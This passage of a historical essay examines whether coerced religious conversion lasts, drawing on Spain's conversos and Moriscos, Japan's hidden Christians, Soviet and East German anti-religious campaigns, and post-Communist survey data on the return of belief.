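The method is imprecise. If the number of statements people agree with varies by about one from person to person, an experiment with 1,500 people in each group has a margin of error of around 7 points either way, while a direct question to all 3,000 would have a margin of less than 2 points. The format itself can also lower the estimate, because people who skim a longer list tend to undercount. Timothy Frye and colleagues, who ran list experiments on Vladimir Putin's popularity in 2015 and again in 2020 and 2021, warned that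 a gap between list and direct results isn't proof of lying. The experiment can also miss some concealment, because someone who agrees with every statement on the list reveals his answer to the sensitive one, and a very frightened person may not trust the researchers' promises at all.

List experiments are also no help with the past, since nobody ran one in Voronezh.

### Claiming the belief that is now in favour

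The opposite mistake is to take people at their word once the pressure has gone. Kuran points out that after a revolution it is prudent to exaggerate one's part in it, so many people claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did. Sunstein says people have recently told him that they never liked diversity programmes but couldn't say so until now. They may well be telling the truth, but someone who had changed his mind only a month before might say the same thing.

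A new regime can also bring new pressure. The crowds that marched against the Shah included communists, industrialists and unveiled women, many of whom had a lot to lose under clerical rule. The crowds of 1979 were therefore a poor measure of support for an Islamic state, just as the Shah's party had been a poor measure of support for him. Kuran told Mounk that something similar had happened in Turkey. Secular governments there suppressed public religion for decades, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan came to power by appealing to people who resented this, and his government then became repressive too. Kuran says that religiosity in Turkey has since fallen sharply. Some people probably did become less religious, while others may never have been as devout as they seemed.

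The same problem arises after state atheism ends. Self-described believers in the first free survey may include people who believed in secret, people who came to believe recently, and people who think a respectable person now ought to say they believe. The best evidence of secret belief is something risky that people did at the time and that no official wanted, such as a secret baptism. In Spain and Japan, such evidence covers centuries.

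### Spain's forced converts

In 1391 mobs attacked Jewish communities across Spain, and tens of thousands of Jews accepted baptism to save their lives. Spaniards called them and their descendants *conversos*. The Church disapproved of forced baptism but held that baptism couldn't be undone. The Church therefore considered a converso who lit Sabbath candles on a Friday night a heretic. The Spanish Inquisition, which the Crown set up with papal approval in 1478, mainly prosecuted such people in its first decades.

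In 1492 Ferdinand and Isabella ordered Spain's remaining Jews to convert or leave within about four months. Their stated reason was that practising Jews were drawing conversos, Jews who had converted to Christianity, back to Judaism. The rulers had concluded that threatening the converts wasn't enough, and that they had to remove the people who could lend them prayer books or tell them the dates of fasts.

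Spain's Muslims faced a similar choice a little later. Granada's 1492 surrender treaty had promised Muslims there that they could keep their religion, but mass baptisms led to a revolt in 1499. By 1502 the Crown had required Muslims throughout Castile to convert or leave, and by 1526 it had done the same in Valencia and Aragon. The converts were known as Moriscos.

After baptism, converts had to attend Mass, confess and take communion at least once a year, have their children baptised and bury their dead as Christians. In 1567 the Crown began to enforce much wider bans on the Moriscos of Granada, covering Arabic, traditional dress and public baths. The Moriscos rebelled the next year. After putting down the revolt, the government deported perhaps 80,000 of them to other parts of Castile.

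The Inquisition relied on neighbours and servants to police private life. Priests read out an Edict of Faith, which listed signs of secret Judaism or Islam and ordered anyone who had seen them to report them. The signs included putting on clean linen for the Sabbath, refusing pork, fasting in Ramadan and washing the dead in a certain way. The accused didn't learn who had denounced them. Those who confessed and repented usually lived, but they could lose their property. The church displayed their penitential garments, marked with their names, for generations.

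This left historians with thousands of trial records, but the prisoners confessed under threat and sometimes under torture, so their confessions are hard to trust as evidence of what they believed. Haim Beinart took the evidence largely at face value and thought that many conversos had remained Jews at heart. Benzion Netanyahu argued that most had assimilated by the 1480s and that the Inquisition was persecuting them for their ancestry. He based this on the writings of rabbis of the time, who increasingly treated the conversos as real Christians. Most historians now take a position between the two, partly because families differed so much.

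Teresa of Ávila's family assimilated. In 1485 the Inquisition in Toledo made her grandfather do public penance for practising Judaism. He moved to Ávila, where nobody knew about it, and his sons married into Old Christian families, which had no known Jewish or Muslim ancestors. Teresa founded convents, and the Church declared her a saint in 1622. Conversos like these lived in towns, spoke Spanish and had a lot to gain from blending in. After 1492 they also had no rabbis, no Hebrew books and no practising Jews nearby. By the middle of the sixteenth century the Inquisition was finding few secret Jews among long-established Spanish converso families.

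Secret Judaism lasted longer among families from Portugal. In 1497 the Portuguese king forced the entire Jewish population to convert, including many who had just fled Spain, and then promised not to investigate their beliefs. The Portuguese Inquisition began only after 1536. Whole communities had therefore converted together and had about forty years to learn to practice Judaism in secret. When they later moved to Spain, trials for Judaism increased again.

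The Moriscos show a similar contrast. In 1504 a Muslim jurist in North Africa advised Spain's converts that they could bow to images, drink wine and eat pork under compulsion, as long as they rejected these things in their hearts, and that they could make up missed prayers at night. Valencia's Moriscos were well placed to follow this advice. They made up about a third of the population and lived mostly in their own villages. Many spoke Arabic, and their landlords protected them because they paid good rents. In Villarrubia de los Ojos, a small town in La Mancha, the historian Trevor Dadson instead found Moriscos who spoke Spanish, held local offices and had Old Christian friends.

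Philip III's government gave up on conversion. Between 1609 and 1614 it expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, starting with Valencia. Officials exempted good Christians who had a certificate from their priest, but a Muslim hiding his faith would also have made sure to be seen taking communion regularly. In the end, ancestry mattered much more than belief. Some of the Moriscos of Villarrubia were expelled and walked home more than once, and their neighbours helped hide them.

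The expulsion makes Spain a poor test of how long coerced conversion lasts, because the government removed many of the people on whom its pressure had failed and kept up the pressure on the rest for another two centuries. The closest thing to a test is what happened to those who escaped. Descendants of Portuguese conversos who reached Amsterdam could live openly as Jews, and many did, but they first had to learn how. Uriel da Costa, who had grown up Catholic in Porto and formed much of his idea of Judaism from the Bible, was dismayed by the rabbis' rules, and the community eventually expelled him. In Tunis, Morisco exiles needed books about Islam in Spanish because they couldn't read Arabic. These exiles had stayed loyal to their ancestors' religion but had lost much of their knowledge of it. They are also a biased sample, since families who had become contented Catholics had less reason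 to leave.

Secrecy could last far longer than this. In 1917 Samuel Schwarz, a Jewish mining engineer from Poland, came across families in the Portuguese town of Belmonte who still practised a form of Judaism at home. Older women passed on the prayers, which were in Portuguese. The women doubted that Schwarz was a Jew because he didn't know these prayers, until he recited one in Hebrew and they recognised *Adonai*, a name for God and nearly the only Hebrew they had left. When rabbis helped the town set up an official Jewish community in the 1980s and 1990s, many of the families joined, but some preferred to go on as before.

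### Japan's hidden Christians

Catholic missionaries reached Japan in 1549, and by the early seventeenth century about 300,000 Japanese were Christian, though not all had chosen to convert. In 1574 Ōmura Sumitada, a Christian lord near Nagasaki, ordered his subjects to convert, and missionaries then spent decades teaching them. The religion was later banned, but it outlasted the ban in his domain, which included some of the villages that hid their Christianity the longest.

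The shogunate, Japan's military government, outlawed Christianity in 1614 and became much stricter after a largely Christian revolt in 1637 and 1638. Every household had to register with a Buddhist temple, whose priest certified that its members weren't Christians. Around Nagasaki, officials made people step on an image of Christ or Mary every year. Groups of about five households shared the blame if one broke the law, and the government paid informers in silver. Officials still couldn't hear what families said privately at home, but AI systems able to monitor private speech might remove that limit.

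The last priest still working in Japan died in 1644. Catholic teaching allows anyone to baptise in an emergency, but only a priest can hear confession or celebrate Mass. The hidden Christians therefore built their religion around the parts that laymen could perform. In many villages one man kept the calendar of feasts and fasts, another baptised the children and a third passed on messages. In place of confession they recited an act of contrition, which missionaries had taught for times when no priest was available, and some recited it at home after stepping on the image. They also went to the temple and held Buddhist funerals for their dead, sometimes with a secret prayer to cancel the Buddhist one.

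Local officials sometimes joined in the pretence. In 1805 they identified more than 5,000 suspects on the Amakusa islands. Punishing so many people would have been embarrassing, so the officials ruled that they had been following an odd local custom, made them renounce it and sent them home.

In March 1865, a group of villagers walked into a church that French priests had just built for foreigners in Nagasaki. One of the women quietly told Father Bernard Petitjean that their hearts were the same as his, and asked where the statue of Mary was. Their communities had kept baptism, the church calendar and devotion to Mary for over two hundred years without clergy.

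Other beliefs and practices had changed. On the island of Ikitsuki, people chanted prayers that were originally in Latin and Portuguese but that no one could understand any longer. *Tenchi hajimari no koto* ("The Beginning of Heaven and Earth"), a sacred story that some communities wrote down in the early nineteenth century, turns Pontius Pilate into two men. In this version, King Herod kills 44,444 children while looking for Jesus, who later suffers and dies partly to make up for their deaths. The missionaries had taught a different reason for his death. Families had also come to honour local martyrs and their own ancestors alongside the Christian God.

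Scholars disagree about how much of this was drift. Nakazono Shigeo, a curator who has studied Ikitsuki for many years, thinks its rites preserve sixteenth-century village Catholicism quite faithfully, and that people practised Buddhism and Shinto alongside them without mixing them. If he is right, some of the strangeness that nineteenth-century priests noticed came from changes in their own Church.

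The government lifted its ban in practice in 1873, after deporting more than 3,000 Christians from the village of Urakami. By common estimates, about half of the hidden Christians rejoined the Catholic Church. The rest stayed apart, many of them on Ikitsuki. The priests wanted them to give up their Buddhist altars and memorial tablets, and often to accept a new baptism in case the old one hadn't been valid. To many families, this meant saying that their ancestors, who had risked death for these rites, had been doing them wrong. The men who had led the rites would also have lost their position to a foreign priest. By then secrecy had become part of the religion, and some people kept performing the rites in secret long after the danger had passed.

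Estimates of the number of hidden Christians in Japan in the 1860s run from about 20,000 to 60,000, at most a fifth of the Christian population of 1614. In most of the country, Christianity had died out within a few generations, and the descendants of those Christians did not return to it when the ban ended. Among them, the shogunate's policy had produced a self-sustaining change, as Buddhist families brought up Buddhist children.

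Hiding a belief seems to work best where whole villages or clans do it together, marry among themselves and have rites they can perform at home. Hiding also cuts believers off from the teachers and books that would have corrected their mistakes, so their religion may change until its founders would barely recognise it. This makes rebound harder to count. A survey of Catholics in Japan in 1880 would have left out the families of Ikitsuki, who had never given up their religion and so saw no need to return to it.

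## Belief that returned after the regime fell

Nobody surveyed how many people still believed when Japan stopped enforcing its ban on Christianity in 1873, but we can measure how belief rebounded after the Soviet campaign against religion. Researchers asked Russians about God in May and June 1991, half a year before the Soviet Union dissolved, and have repeated the questions ever since. The size of the rebound depends a great deal on which question they asked.

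### The Soviet campaign

The government attacked the churches in waves. The number of Orthodox churches fell from 54,000 in 1914 to 39,000 in 1928, by Froese's count, and then to 4,200 in 1941. Stalin relaxed the pressure during the war with Germany, and by 1945 the number had risen to 16,000. Nikita Khrushchev began a new campaign in 1959, which left about 7,500 by 1966.

The violence also varied over time. In the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution, Bolsheviks often killed priests, monks and nuns while seizing church property. More systematic persecution began in the 1930s. After the disappointing census of 1937, Emelian Yaroslavsky, who ran the League of Militant Atheists, said that "several hundred reactionary zealots of religion" needed to be exterminated, and the police shot many times that number. After the Second World War, the usual penalty for open belief was a blocked career.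 Even in the early 1980s, the Communist Party could expel an official because his son-in-law sang in a church choir.

The League was supposed to convince people where force couldn't. It claimed 87,000 members in 1926 and 5.7 million in 1932. The later figure was three times the Party's membership, so the lists were probably padded. Yaroslavsky planned a million local cells, one for every factory, school and collective farm. Schools gave daily lessons against religion and sometimes told children to convert a family member. One grammar exercise had pupils recite that a mullah doesn't understand the Koran he reads from, and that he says prayers for money.

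Officials tried to replace festivals and family ceremonies, which they found harder to suppress than churches. They introduced a six-day week, which made it difficult to keep Sundays free, and made 25 and 26 December compulsory working days in honour of industry. "Red" weddings had robed officials, candles and an altar with Soviet symbols. The best figures on these substitutes come from Estonia, where the authorities launched a summer coming-of-age festival to compete with Lutheran confirmation. In 1957 the festival drew 36 young people, while 10,000 were confirmed in church. By 1961 the festival drew 7,000 and 2,730 were confirmed, and in 1970 there were fewer than 500 confirmations.

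The Soviet government kept no figures on church attendance, so the economist Laurence Iannaccone estimated it from an international survey in which adults recalled how often they and their parents had gone to church when they were children. The answers, sorted by the date of each childhood, give a rough history from 1925 to 1985. Attendance fell steeply in the late 1920s and then declined slowly for more than fifty years. People misremember their childhoods, but ordinary forgetting wouldn't produce a sudden drop just as the mass closures of churches began.

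In Western Europe, children go to church at least as often as their parents, since even lukewarm parents tend to think children should go. In Soviet Russia, children went less often than their parents. Some parents must have taught them prayers at home, which no survey could track, but the antireligious campaign had clearly badly damaged the usual ways of passing on faith.

### Affiliation, belief and attendance

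Andrew Greeley, a Catholic priest and sociologist at the University of Chicago, analysed a 1991 survey of 2,964 Russians. *Some notes on a survey of religion*, in East-West Church & Ministry Report, says that almost half the respondents believed in God, and that almost half of those believers said they had once been atheists. That leaves about a quarter of the population who had believed before. *Patterns of Religious Change in Postsoviet Russia* (Krindatch, 2004) cites a matching estimate from Greeley's work that three in four Russians did not believe in God in the mid-1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev began to liberalise the country, and that only one in ten had been brought up Orthodox.

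The International Social Survey Programme, a group of researchers who ask the same questions in about 50 countries, surveyed Russians about religion in 1991, 1998 and 2008. Pew Research Center's *Russians Return to Religion, But Not to Church* (2014) compares the results:

| Share of Russian adults who | 1991 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call themselves Orthodox | 31% | 72% | +41 pp |
| Have no religion | 61% | 18% | −43 pp |
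| Call themselves at least somewhat religious | 11% | 54% | +43 pp |
| Believe in God | 38% | 56% | +18 pp |
| Attend services at least monthly | 2% | 7% | +5 pp |

The 1991 figure for belief is lower than Greeley's, probably because the two analyses used different cutoffs between belief and doubt.

Measured by affiliation, very little of the imposed change lasted. In *After Atheism*, Froese (2004) uses estimates that the Orthodox share of Russia's population fell from 76 percent in 1900 to 28 percent in 1970. The share was 72 percent in 2008, so Russians had regained 44 of the 48 lost points, and only about 8 percent of the decline remained. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from different sources, but no reasonable correction would show that the Soviet effort succeeded.

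Belief recovered less than affiliation. If 72 percent of adults called themselves Orthodox and 56 percent said they believed in God, at least 16 percent called themselves Orthodox without saying they believed.

Attendance hardly recovered, but Soviet repression may not be the only reason. Russians weren't especially diligent churchgoers under the tsars, when the government supported the Church regardless of attendance. Orthodox Christians elsewhere don't go very often either. In Pew Research Center's *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe* (2017), based on interviews with more than 25,000 people in 18 countries, 6 percent of Orthodox Russians said they went to church every week. The figure was 17 percent in Greece, which never had a Communist government. But it was also 17 percent in Georgia, which went through the same Soviet campaign as Russia, and 21 percent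 in formerly Communist Romania. The campaign probably lowered attendance in Russia, but we can't tell by how much from low attendance alone.

In the same survey, 71 percent of Russians called themselves Orthodox and 75 percent said they believed in God, but only 15 percent said religion was very important in their lives. The survey's figures on upbringing also suggest that people's memories may be unreliable. In 2015 and 2016, 63 percent of Russian adults said they had been raised Orthodox, compared with one in ten in Greeley's work. Some of them had grown up after 1991, but far too few to explain the difference. Some respondents may have said they were raised Orthodox because a grandmother had them baptised. Some may also remember their childhoods differently to fit their present identity.

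Since then pollsters have disagreed about the trend. Goble's *After Falling from 80 Percent in 2010 to 65 Percent in 2020* (2025) reports that the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation, found 80 percent Orthodox in 2010, 65 percent in 2020 and 73 percent in October 2025. Interfax's *Almost two-thirds of Russians identify as Orthodox Christian* (2025) reports that another pollster, the Public Opinion Foundation, put the Orthodox share at 61 percent in April 2025. The Pillar's *Survey* (2026) describes the foundation's survey for an Orthodox university early the next year, which found 65 percent, down from 78 percent fifteen years before. TASS, the state news agency, reported a third pollster's finding that 83 percent of Russians called themselves believers in 2025, up from 76 percent four years earlier. "Believer" includes Muslims and people with no church, so this figure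 isn't comparable with the Orthodox shares, but the trends still conflict.

There is less to argue about on religious practice. In a 2023 Levada Center survey, 72 percent of respondents were Orthodox, 45 percent called themselves religious and 12 percent attended services at least monthly. That Easter, 70 percent painted eggs and 5 percent went to a service. Evangelical Focus' *55% of Russians do not attend church, survey says* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the share attending monthly had reached 16 percent, while 55 percent never attended. The share who never attended had risen 11 points in eight months, which looks more like a quirk of the survey than a sudden change in habits. The Orthodox university's survey points to a small, increasingly devout core, since the share of Orthodox Russians who take communion every month rose from 2 percent in 2011 to 5 percent in 2026.

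### Froese's monopoly argument

Froese bases his explanation for the campaign's failure on research on established churches. When a church has state funding and no competition, its clergy have little reason to care what members think and tend to become lazy. He argues that Soviet atheism was a church of this kind. The government paid the lecturers and silenced the priests, so the atheists never had to learn what would persuade people. The Party didn't permit open discussion of the weak points in its doctrine, known as scientific atheism, and few able people wanted to work on it. Between 1957 and 1963, only three people in the country defended doctoral dissertations on the subject. Public lecturers often knew little about either science or religion, and audience members embarrassed them with questions about modern physics.

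The doctrine also tended to attack claims that believers didn't make. Propagandists put holy water under a microscope to show that it was ordinary water. They publicized the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin's remark that he hadn't seen God in space. One pamphlet presented prayers and tractors as alternatives, but the peasants saw no need to choose. They fixed crosses to the tractors, and priests held thanksgiving services when new tractors arrived.

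Froese overstates this a little. Orthodox tradition did hold that saints' bodies decay more slowly than others, so officials who dug up saints and displayed their remains were testing something people believed. A museum exhibit on why Noah's ark couldn't have held all the animals was also a fair reply to anyone who took the story literally. These arguments may have failed because few people's faith rested on the claims they disputed.

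A bigger difficulty is that the collapse of atheism Froese is trying to explain may not have happened as he describes. He says that atheism virtually disappeared once communism fell, dropping from under a quarter of Russians to around 5 percent, but his figures come from an encyclopedia whose data churches and religious workers collect. Other surveys from the same years found much more unbelief. In June 1996, 44 percent of Russian men and 24 percent of women described themselves as atheists, according to Lehmann's *Attitude Toward Religion Among Russians*. Two years later, 46 percent of respondents in another poll called themselves non-believers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Half of Russians in Poll Say They Are Atheists*. Militant atheism may have vanished with the jobs that depended on it, but unbelief was still common several years after anyone had a reason to profess it.

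The theory behind the argument also predicts that religion should grow fastest where churches have to compete. Froese tested this across the former Soviet republics. Religious growth had a correlation of −0.19 with the variety of religions in a republic and 0.11 with the strictness of its religious laws. Neither differs reliably from zero, and both have the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts. The strongest growth was often in dominant churches that governments favoured, which the theory predicts will be sluggish. Froese replies that atheism had been the competitor, and that its collapse left the old churches unopposed. That may be right, but if the theory allows dominant churches either to stagnate or to grow, it needs a way to predict which will happen.

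Weak atheist arguments can't be what brought Russians back to religion, because Estonians and East Germans heard much the same arguments and stayed secular. Estonia is the strongest counterexample. It had the same doctrine and the same kind of lecturers as Russia, and came under Soviet rule only in 1940, yet in Pew's later survey 45 percent of Estonians had no religion and only 44 percent believed in God.

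Even in countries where religion collapsed, most of the people who left it ended up indifferent rather than atheist. Among Estonians, 9 percent called themselves atheists, while 35 percent said they were "nothing in particular". Among Czechs, the least religious people in the survey, the figures were 25 and 46 percent. This is roughly what we'd expect if the state had managed to close churches but had nothing attractive to offer in their place.

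### Hidden believers, new believers and a national church

Alternatively, much of the belief may never have gone away. Preference falsification was certainly common, and White and McAllister (1997) note that young, well-educated believers had good reason to hide their faith if they wanted a career. The especially fast growth in affiliation among university graduates after 1991 is consistent with this explanation.

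Hidden belief seems to explain only part of the return, though. People who had been pretending would need only a few safe years to stop, but Pew Research Center found that the share of Russians with a religion rose almost as much between 1998 and 2008 as between 1991 and 1998. By 2003, hardly anyone was still afraid to admit to being Orthodox. The increase was also slightly larger among people under 50 than among older people, who were more likely to have had a religious childhood. And many of the believers of 1991 told interviewers that they used to be atheists. In the 1998 poll, 31 percent of Russians said they had always believed in God and 13 percent said they had come to believe after professing atheism. Taken with Greeley's figures, this suggests that roughly a quarter to a third of the population had kept a private belief throughout. That is a large group for a state to have missed,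 but it's less than half the number who now call themselves Orthodox.

Greeley saw a similar pattern elsewhere in Eastern Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Survey Finds Upsurge in Religious Devotion* reports that middle-aged people, who had spent nearly all their lives under socialism, were less likely than the young to believe in life after death. The young therefore can't simply have kept a belief their parents had lost.

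Many of the new Orthodox seem to have wanted a connection with their country. The shift began before the regime fell. In 1988 the Church celebrated a thousand years of Christianity in the region, and a Wilson Center article describes how Gorbachev's government stopped treating religion as a backward leftover and presented it as part of the nation's history. Russians with no particular views about God could now take part in religion as patriots.

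For its 2017 report, Pew asked Russians who had grown up without a religion but were now Orthodox which of seven reasons had been important to them. Fifty-three percent said that being religious had become acceptable in society, 45 percent wanted a connection with their national heritage, and 41 percent had unmet spiritual needs. Only 3 percent mentioned enjoying the services. Among all Orthodox Russians, 52 percent said their religion was mainly a matter of national culture or family tradition, and 35 percent said it was mainly a matter of personal faith. This explains why affiliation recovered so much more than attendance, since people can be Orthodox in this sense without going to church.

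The link between church and national identity also helps explain what happened in Estonia. German landowners had brought Lutheranism to Estonia, and the Lutheran leadership later gave in to Soviet demands. Only 15 percent of Estonians thought that being Lutheran mattered for being truly Estonian, while a majority of Russians thought that a true Russian should be Orthodox. When the Soviet pressure ended, Estonians could therefore reclaim their national identity without returning to the church.

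The third influence is the post-Soviet state. A 1997 Russian law recognised Orthodoxy's special role in the country's history and made life harder for newer religious groups, and the government and the Church have since grown much closer. Re: Russia (2025) argues that official promotion of Orthodoxy leads more people to declare themselves religious. The share of Russians who say religion plays an important part in their lives rose from about 31 percent around 2010 to 40 percent in the early 2020s.

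State support can't have started the revival, because much of the growth came while the government was weak and the law was still fairly even-handed. Nor does state support guarantee further growth. The share of Russians who identified as Orthodox in Levada's polls fell by 15 points between 2010 and 2020, while the alliance between Church and state was getting stronger. Ash (2026), in *How the Russian Orthodox Church is recruiting for the Ukraine war*, reports that public trust in the Church has been falling as its leaders align themselves with the state. Still, some people who now tell pollsters they are Orthodox are presumably giving the answer they think is expected. To that extent the revival is a maintained change, and it is hard to say how much of it would survive under a government that didn't care whether people were Orthodox.

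### What lasted in the Virgin Lands

National averages can hide places where the change in belief under Soviet rule lasted. In 1954 Khrushchev began the Virgin Lands Campaign, which sent hundreds of thousands of people to plough the steppes of Kazakhstan and southern Siberia for grain. Many of them belonged to the Komsomol, the Communist youth league. Peng (2024), in *God is not back*, compared districts to test whether the campaign had a lasting effect on religion in eastern Russia.

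The ploughed districts may have been less religious to begin with, and Peng dealt with this in two ways. The first, matching, pairs each ploughed district with unploughed ones that resemble it in other respects, including, where the records allow, its population before the revolution. The second uses an instrumental variable, which is something that influenced where the campaign went but should have no other connection with religion today. The land's suitability for crops can serve as one, because the planners chose districts partly for their soil, and soil doesn't directly affect belief. If districts with suitable soil are now less religious, the campaign is the most likely reason. The method fails if good soil affects religion by some other route, for example by attracting a different sort of settler long before Khrushchev.

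Peng found that religion still plays a smaller role in the ploughed districts sixty years later. This may be because Komsomol members settled there and because the social ties that had held the older communities together were destroyed.

The district could have become less religious without the campaign persuading anyone to stop believing, because the settlers were young and already more secular than the average villager, and if they stayed, they may have raised children like themselves. Some of the evidence also consists of churches, monasteries and cathedrals that existed in 2020, and a town founded in the 1950s has no old church to restore. Still, the change has sustained itself for a generation after the Soviet Union fell. The government had also spent decades closing churches all over Russia, but Russians went back to calling themselves Orthodox. In the Virgin Lands, it changed who lived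 near whom in order to grow wheat, and that effect lasted. Japan's hidden Christians kept their faith in settled villages where everyone was related, which were nearly the opposite of the new farms of the 1950s.

### Poland, Albania and the Czech lands

Catholic belief in Poland had little room to rebound. In 1991, after more than forty years of Communist rule, 96 percent of Poles were Catholic. The Church answered to Rome, so the government couldn't take it over as the Soviet state had taken over the Orthodox hierarchy, and Froese thinks that its steady opposition to the Party made it stronger. For many Poles, going to Mass was a way of being Polish under a government that Moscow had imposed. After Communist rule ended, the Catholic share fell, reaching 87 percent by 2015, and more Poles said religion had been important in their childhood homes than said it was important to them now. Perhaps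 the state's hostility had kept religious commitment higher than it would have been in a free country.

Albania's government went further than any other, closing every mosque and church in 1967 under Enver Hoxha and banning religion outright until 1990. Most Albanians nonetheless went back to their families' religions, at least in name. In the 2011 census, more than half called themselves Muslim, about one in six said they were Christian, and only 2 or 3 percent said they were atheists. One reason may be that the ban lasted just 23 years, so most parents in 1990 could remember life before it. The return seems to have been shallow. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey of Muslims, no more than half in any Balkan country, including Albania, said religion was very important to them, compared with the great majority in the Middle East. But no comparable survey exists from the early 1990s, so nobody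 can say how much of the old devotion the ban destroyed. Albania had several religions, none of them tied to national identity as Catholicism was in Poland.

Czechs had reasons to distrust the Church long before the Communists arrived. Many of their ancestors had broken with Rome after the Church burned the reformer Jan Hus in 1415. In the seventeenth century the Catholic Habsburgs, who ruled the country from Vienna, crushed the Protestants and forced the population back into the Church. By the usual measures this was one of the most successful coerced conversions in Europe, since the country stayed overwhelmingly Catholic for well over two hundred years. After the Habsburg empire collapsed in 1918, about 1.5 million Czechs left the Church in the early years of independence, and half of them joined no other.

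The Communists who took power in 1948 were therefore pushing Czechs in a direction many were already going. Interest in religion rose briefly after the regime fell in 1989, perhaps mostly as a gesture against it, and then the decline resumed. The Catholic share fell from 44 percent in 1991 to 21 percent in 2015, without any state pressure. Of the Czechs who had given up a religion as adults, 82 percent told Pew they had gradually drifted away.

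## How East German secularization outlived the state that imposed it

Czechs were already leaving the Church when the Communists took power, so it is hard to say how much of the later decline the government caused. Germany allows a better estimate. From 1949 it was divided into two states, and only the eastern one, the German Democratic Republic (GDR), campaigned against religion. West Germany can therefore serve as a comparison, since it was similar but had no such campaign.

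Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf's *Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?* (2020) treats the division of Germany as a natural experiment, in which events sort people into treated and untreated groups much as a researcher would. Germans had no say in which army occupied their town in 1945, and from 1961 the Berlin Wall stopped most of those who wanted to move to the other side.

| | 1950 | 1990 |
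|---|---|---|
| East Germany: Protestant | 80.5% | 24.0% |
| East Germany: Catholic | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| East Germany: no religion | 7.6% | 69.3% |
| West Germany: Protestant | 51.2% | 39.5% |
| West Germany: Catholic | 45.2% | 43.0% |
| West Germany: no religion | 3.7% | 11–12% |

The share of people without a religion rose by about 62 percentage points in the East and 8 in the West. If the East would otherwise have followed the West, the regime accounts for roughly 54 of those 62 points.

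### Schools, careers and the Jugendweihe

Although the GDR's constitution promised freedom of religion, officials obstructed church activities, and Christians risked their careers and their children's education. Schools began to drop religious instruction in 1946, and the churches moved it to their own buildings. After morning lessons full of socialist ideology, children went to the Pioneers, a scout-like organisation for ages 6 to 14, or, when they were older, to the Free German Youth. Membership was voluntary, but children who didn't join faced ridicule. School and youth groups together took up much of a child's waking day.

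In 1954 the ruling party also set up a rival to confirmation, the *Jugendweihe* or "youth consecration". Young people went through it at 14, around Easter, when Protestants held confirmations. After a year of classes they pledged allegiance to the state in front of their families and received a book. Adults then addressed them with the formal *Sie*, and many of the teenagers had their first glass of alcohol.

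Few families were interested at first, but in 1958 the party pressured them heavily through schools and workplaces. Officials publicly singled out children who refused and often kept them out of higher education. The share of 14-year-olds taking part rose from under 1 percent in 1953 to 74 percent in 1958 and 99 percent in 1960. Confirmations, which had covered about 80 percent of the age group in the early 1950s, fell to 33 percent in 1958. The two 1958 figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some children must have done both.

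The fall in baptisms probably mattered more than the pledge, since a 14-year-old can recite a pledge without meaning it. The churches baptised 85.8 percent of newborns in 1950 and 28.3 percent in 1970. In a 1992 survey of East Germans, 32 percent of those born in the 1940s said they had never had a religion, compared with 77 percent of those born in the 1960s.

This could happen without the parents changing their minds. Stolz and colleagues think that even religious parents gave way because they didn't want to spoil their children's chances. In Kelman's terms, these parents were complying, while their children had no faith to hide and so didn't need to comply.

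Some parents refused the Jugendweihe. *"Forced" Secularity?* (Wohlrab-Sahr, 2011) quotes a Catholic couple whose son's headteacher warned that the boy would have trouble getting an apprenticeship without it. They refused anyway, and admitted that he had some problems as a result. Another interviewee remembered the ceremony as an obligation, "like being vaccinated".

### How much of the decline the state caused

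The two Germanies weren't identical before 1949, and Stolz and colleagues discuss three differences that could distort the comparison:

1. The East was mostly Protestant, and Protestants tend to practise less than Catholics. For their main statistical analysis, they therefore compared only Protestants and people without a religion on each side.
2. The East was slightly less religious to begin with, probably because Social Democrats hostile to religion had been strong there since the late nineteenth century. But before 1945 people in the two regions had left the churches at almost the same rate.
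3. About 3.4 million people left the GDR between 1949 and 1961, and believers had more reason to go. Even if every one of them had belonged to a church, however, their departure would have raised the share without a religion by only 1.7 points. It actually rose by 17.6 points over those years.

The last calculation covers only church membership. If the most devout members left, the churches lost more than their membership figures show, and the parents who stayed may have been easier to discourage.

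A more basic objection is that religion was going to decline anyway. The sociologist David Voas proposed in 2009 that all Western and Central European countries go through the same secular transition at the same speed, over about two centuries, and differ only in when they start. In his account, most families pass from devotion to unbelief through "fuzzy fidelity", a loose attachment to religion without much practice. The fuzzy group first grows as devout families drift into it, then shrinks as their descendants drop religion entirely. If every country follows this path whatever its government does, forty years of socialism should have made little difference.

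Stolz and colleagues tested this with survey data from 2002. Voas's curve put 91 percent of West Germans in the right category (religious, fuzzy or secular). When they placed East Germany at the same point on the curve, the curve put only 68 percent of East Germans in the right category, the worst result for any country. East Germans were much more secular than the curve predicted, and fewer were fuzzy. Giving East Germany its own starting date raised the figure to 93 percent, but this implies that the East began to secularise long before the West and took two centuries to do so, which the church records rule out.

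In the Voas model, people also keep the level of religion they grew up with, and society becomes less religious because each generation is less religious than the last. But in East Germany, even people who had grown up before the GDR existed were more secular than the curve predicts, so many must have become secular as adults.

Stolz and colleagues then asked whether the gap between East and West after reunification came from people leaving the church or never joining it. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third. They applied it to the Protestant Church's surveys from 1992, 2002 and 2012, excluding people who had moved between East and West.

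On a five-step scale of church attendance, West Germans averaged 0.84 steps higher than East Germans. Adjusting for age, sex, education and similar factors barely changed this gap. Also adjusting for whether people had a religion shrank it to 0.07 steps, so affiliation accounted for more than 90 percent of it. Affiliation accounted for 92 percent of the gap in belief in God, although a clear difference remained.

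Protestants in the East went to church nearly as often as Protestants in the West, but there were far fewer of them. This is evidence against the idea that East Germans left the church on paper and kept their faith at home. It is weaker evidence about what the state did, because having no religion and not going to church are almost the same thing, and the surveys measured both at once. Some people had surely stopped believing before they left. The timing is better evidence of the state's effect, since confirmations collapsed in the year the party cracked down.

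### Atheist conviction or no religion at all

The party wanted citizens to be convinced atheists, and in 1963 the University of Jena set up a chair of scientific atheism on the Soviet model. Guigo-Patzelt (2025) takes the subtitle of *Scientific Atheism in East Germany (1963–1990)* from an East German joke about ways to catch a lion, in which the Marxist-Leninist philosopher catches a hare and talks to it until it admits to being a lion.

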